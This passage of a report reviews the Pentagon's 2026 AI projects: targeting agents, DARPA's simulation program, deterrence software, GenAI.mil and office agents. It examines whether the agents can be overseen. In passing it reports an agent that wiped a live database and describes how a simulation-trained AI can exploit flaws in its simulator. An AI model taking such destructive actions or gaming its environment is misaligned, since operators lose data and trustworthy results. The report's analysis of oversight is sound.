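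That promise leaves the agents with much influence. If they examine 200 possible targets and present three, the commander sees only those three and may never learn why the software dropped the others or what evidence it overlooked about the ones it kept. Showing the commander the original images and their dates alongside the agents' summary would be a useful safeguard. Oliverio reported that critics raised concerns about the same step at a September hearing, saying that AI targeting may outpace human authentication.

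The war with Iran provides little evidence about how well Agent Network works. Stanley credited Maven and the War Data Platform with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds" during the war. He also said they cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours, so the two claims must refer to different parts of the process. Maven had been in development for seven years by his count, and the Pentagon announced Agent Network about two months after the 38-day campaign. There are no published test results for the new agents and no public account of which units use them.

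The CDAO is helping U.S. Indo-Pacific Command with a related but less dangerous tool, the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which supports decisions about supplies and risk. Mistakes there could still leave a unit without fuel, but staff would usually have more time to catch them.

### Whether anyone can govern the agents

Critics of the June announcement doubted the agents' accuracy and the Pentagon's ability to supervise them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a mathematical argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so it can't reliably solve tasks that need more calculation than that and may invent an answer.

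Fifteen supply stops, for instance, can be visited in about 1.3 trillion different orders, far too many for a model to compare while producing one token. But a model can write out many tokens of reasoning first, and an agent can hand the problem to an ordinary route-planning program. Sikka's argument therefore applies to a model's quick reply, not to an agent with time and tools. It still matters here because an agent that must deliver options "within seconds" has less time to reason and use tools.

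Illia Pashkov, who founded a technology company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". For the military, that means restricting what each agent may read or change, recording its actions and making a named officer responsible for it.

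This gets harder as agents multiply. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said there was great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge and governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official meant agents across the department, most of which have nothing to do with targeting. The Pentagon could closely supervise a few dozen targeting agents even if it lost track of thousands that draft emails, provided it kept the two groups separate.

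Training is another weakness. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) warned that users without training in AI and analysis often let models do their critical thinking. It recommended putting agents into war games and testing how staffs cope when an enemy attacks the computers and radio links the agents depend on.

### Ender's Foundry: learning tactics in simulation

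Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up military simulation, including what the memo calls "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". In these loops, developers would use simulated battles to improve their systems, and data from real operations would make the simulations more accurate. The name presumably comes from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real fleet while believing it is a war simulation.

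DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is carrying out the project through a program called DISCORD (DARPA, 2026). The agency wants software that invents tactics an enemy cannot "poison, stymie, or accurately predict". According to FedOps, the software would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and give commanders several strategies to switch between as conditions change.

A detailed battle simulation may run too slowly to help during a battle. DARPA therefore wants companies skilled in reduced-order modeling, which replaces a detailed physical simulation with a simpler one that keeps its main behavior. It also wants software that corrects its model of how things move as new data arrive. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* lists three parts: the tactics software, teamwork between people and machines,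 and experiments in adapting live.

An AI system can become very good at beating a simulated enemy by exploiting mistakes in the simulation. If the simulated air defenses always take 20 seconds to reload, for example, the software may learn an attack that fails against a crew that needs only ten. Stanley said data from live exercises would inform Ender's Foundry. That data should expose some of these errors, though an American unit playing the enemy may not behave like a Chinese one.

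DARPA published its call for proposals on 15 May, with a deadline of 9 July. Hegseth had wanted users to give their first demonstration by that same day. The program will last 24 months and fund several companies, but there is no public record of an award. Other parts of Ender's Foundry may have moved faster, since Stanley described a wider simulation environment developed with DARPA.

### Open Arsenal and Project Grant

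The memo says Open Arsenal will turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". The project begins with technical intelligence, the study of foreign equipment. For example, soldiers might recover an enemy drone, engineers might identify its radio frequencies, and programmers might load them into American jammers. That kind of software change could realistically take hours, but a new missile also needs parts, a production line and safety tests, and AI can't shorten all of those to hours.

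No solicitation, award or demonstration for Open Arsenal is public, nor is its sponsor. Stanley said only that the project was helping to connect military and intelligence data. Much of the work may be secret, so the lack of public information doesn't mean the project has failed.

Project Grant is the hardest of the seven to interpret. The memo says it will change deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the Pentagon has not publicly explained the phrase. "Static postures" probably refers to forces that stay in place to discourage an attack, such as a fighter squadron in Japan, and "speculation" to guessing that their presence deters one.

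"Dynamic pressure" could then mean a series of smaller moves, each adjusted to the rival's response. The Pacific command might send a ship through a disputed strait one month and move missile launchers to an allied island the next. Software would use intelligence to estimate which move had changed the rival's behavior. The results would be "interpretable" if officers could see the evidence behind the estimate.

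Indo-Pacific Command's role as co-lead and Stanley's description of joining military and intelligence data both fit this reading. But the pressure could also be economic or digital, or Project Grant could be a planning tool that never recommends a move. The name is inconclusive because it may refer to Ulysses S. Grant, who wore down the Confederate army with continuous attacks in 1864 and 1865, but Stanley writes it in capitals, like an acronym.

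If the first reading is right, the software has the difficult task of determining whether an American move caused a rival to change its behavior. Flights by Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan might fall from 12 a week to seven after such a move because Beijing was deterred, because of a storm or because an exercise had ended. The rival might also mistake repeated pressure for preparations to attack. There is no public solicitation, award or result for this project either.

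### GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents

Despite its head start on the other projects, GenAI.mil is still limited to unclassified work. The memo promised leading models "at all classification levels". Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had trained more than 30,000 people, about 2.5 percent of its 1.2 million users at the time.

Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce "the playbook for rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment" for ordinary administrative work. The playbook would explain how an office could build an agent to do a routine job, whereas GenAI.mil provides a chatbot. For an agent that checks purchase requests, the playbook might specify which records it may open, how to test it on old requests and when it must ask a person. Other offices could then reuse the design.

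There is no public version of the playbook and no known contract for it. The nearest result is GenAI.mil's Agent Factory, through which the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May, according to Stanley. That is one agent for every 20 users. Some agents search federal law and others answer questions about the law of armed conflict. Stanley did not say how many people used the agents regularly, or how many of the agents could do more than answer questions from a set of documents. The total shows that agents had become easy to build, but it doesn't measure whether they changed how offices work.

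### Promised and demonstrated

| Project | Promised in January 2026 | Publicly shown by 9 July | Known state in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI, tested with elite units | Four-drone strike in January; 25 companies chosen for a June field test, results unpublished | Under Task Force Easy; no public delivery of a swarm package |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management, from planning to strikes | Launch announced in June; no published demonstration | No public test results or list of users |
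| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation that learns from operations | DARPA's call for proposals, which closed on 9 July | No public awards |
| Open Arsenal | Weapons from intelligence "in hours not years" | Launched by May; nothing demonstrated publicly | Unknown |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" | Launched by May, with Indo-Pacific Command as co-lead; nothing demonstrated publicly | Unknown |
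| GenAI.mil | Leading models for three million people at all classification levels | Gemini in wide use for unclassified work | Three companies' chatbots, still only for unclassified work |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying office agents | More than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil by May | No public playbook or measure of results |
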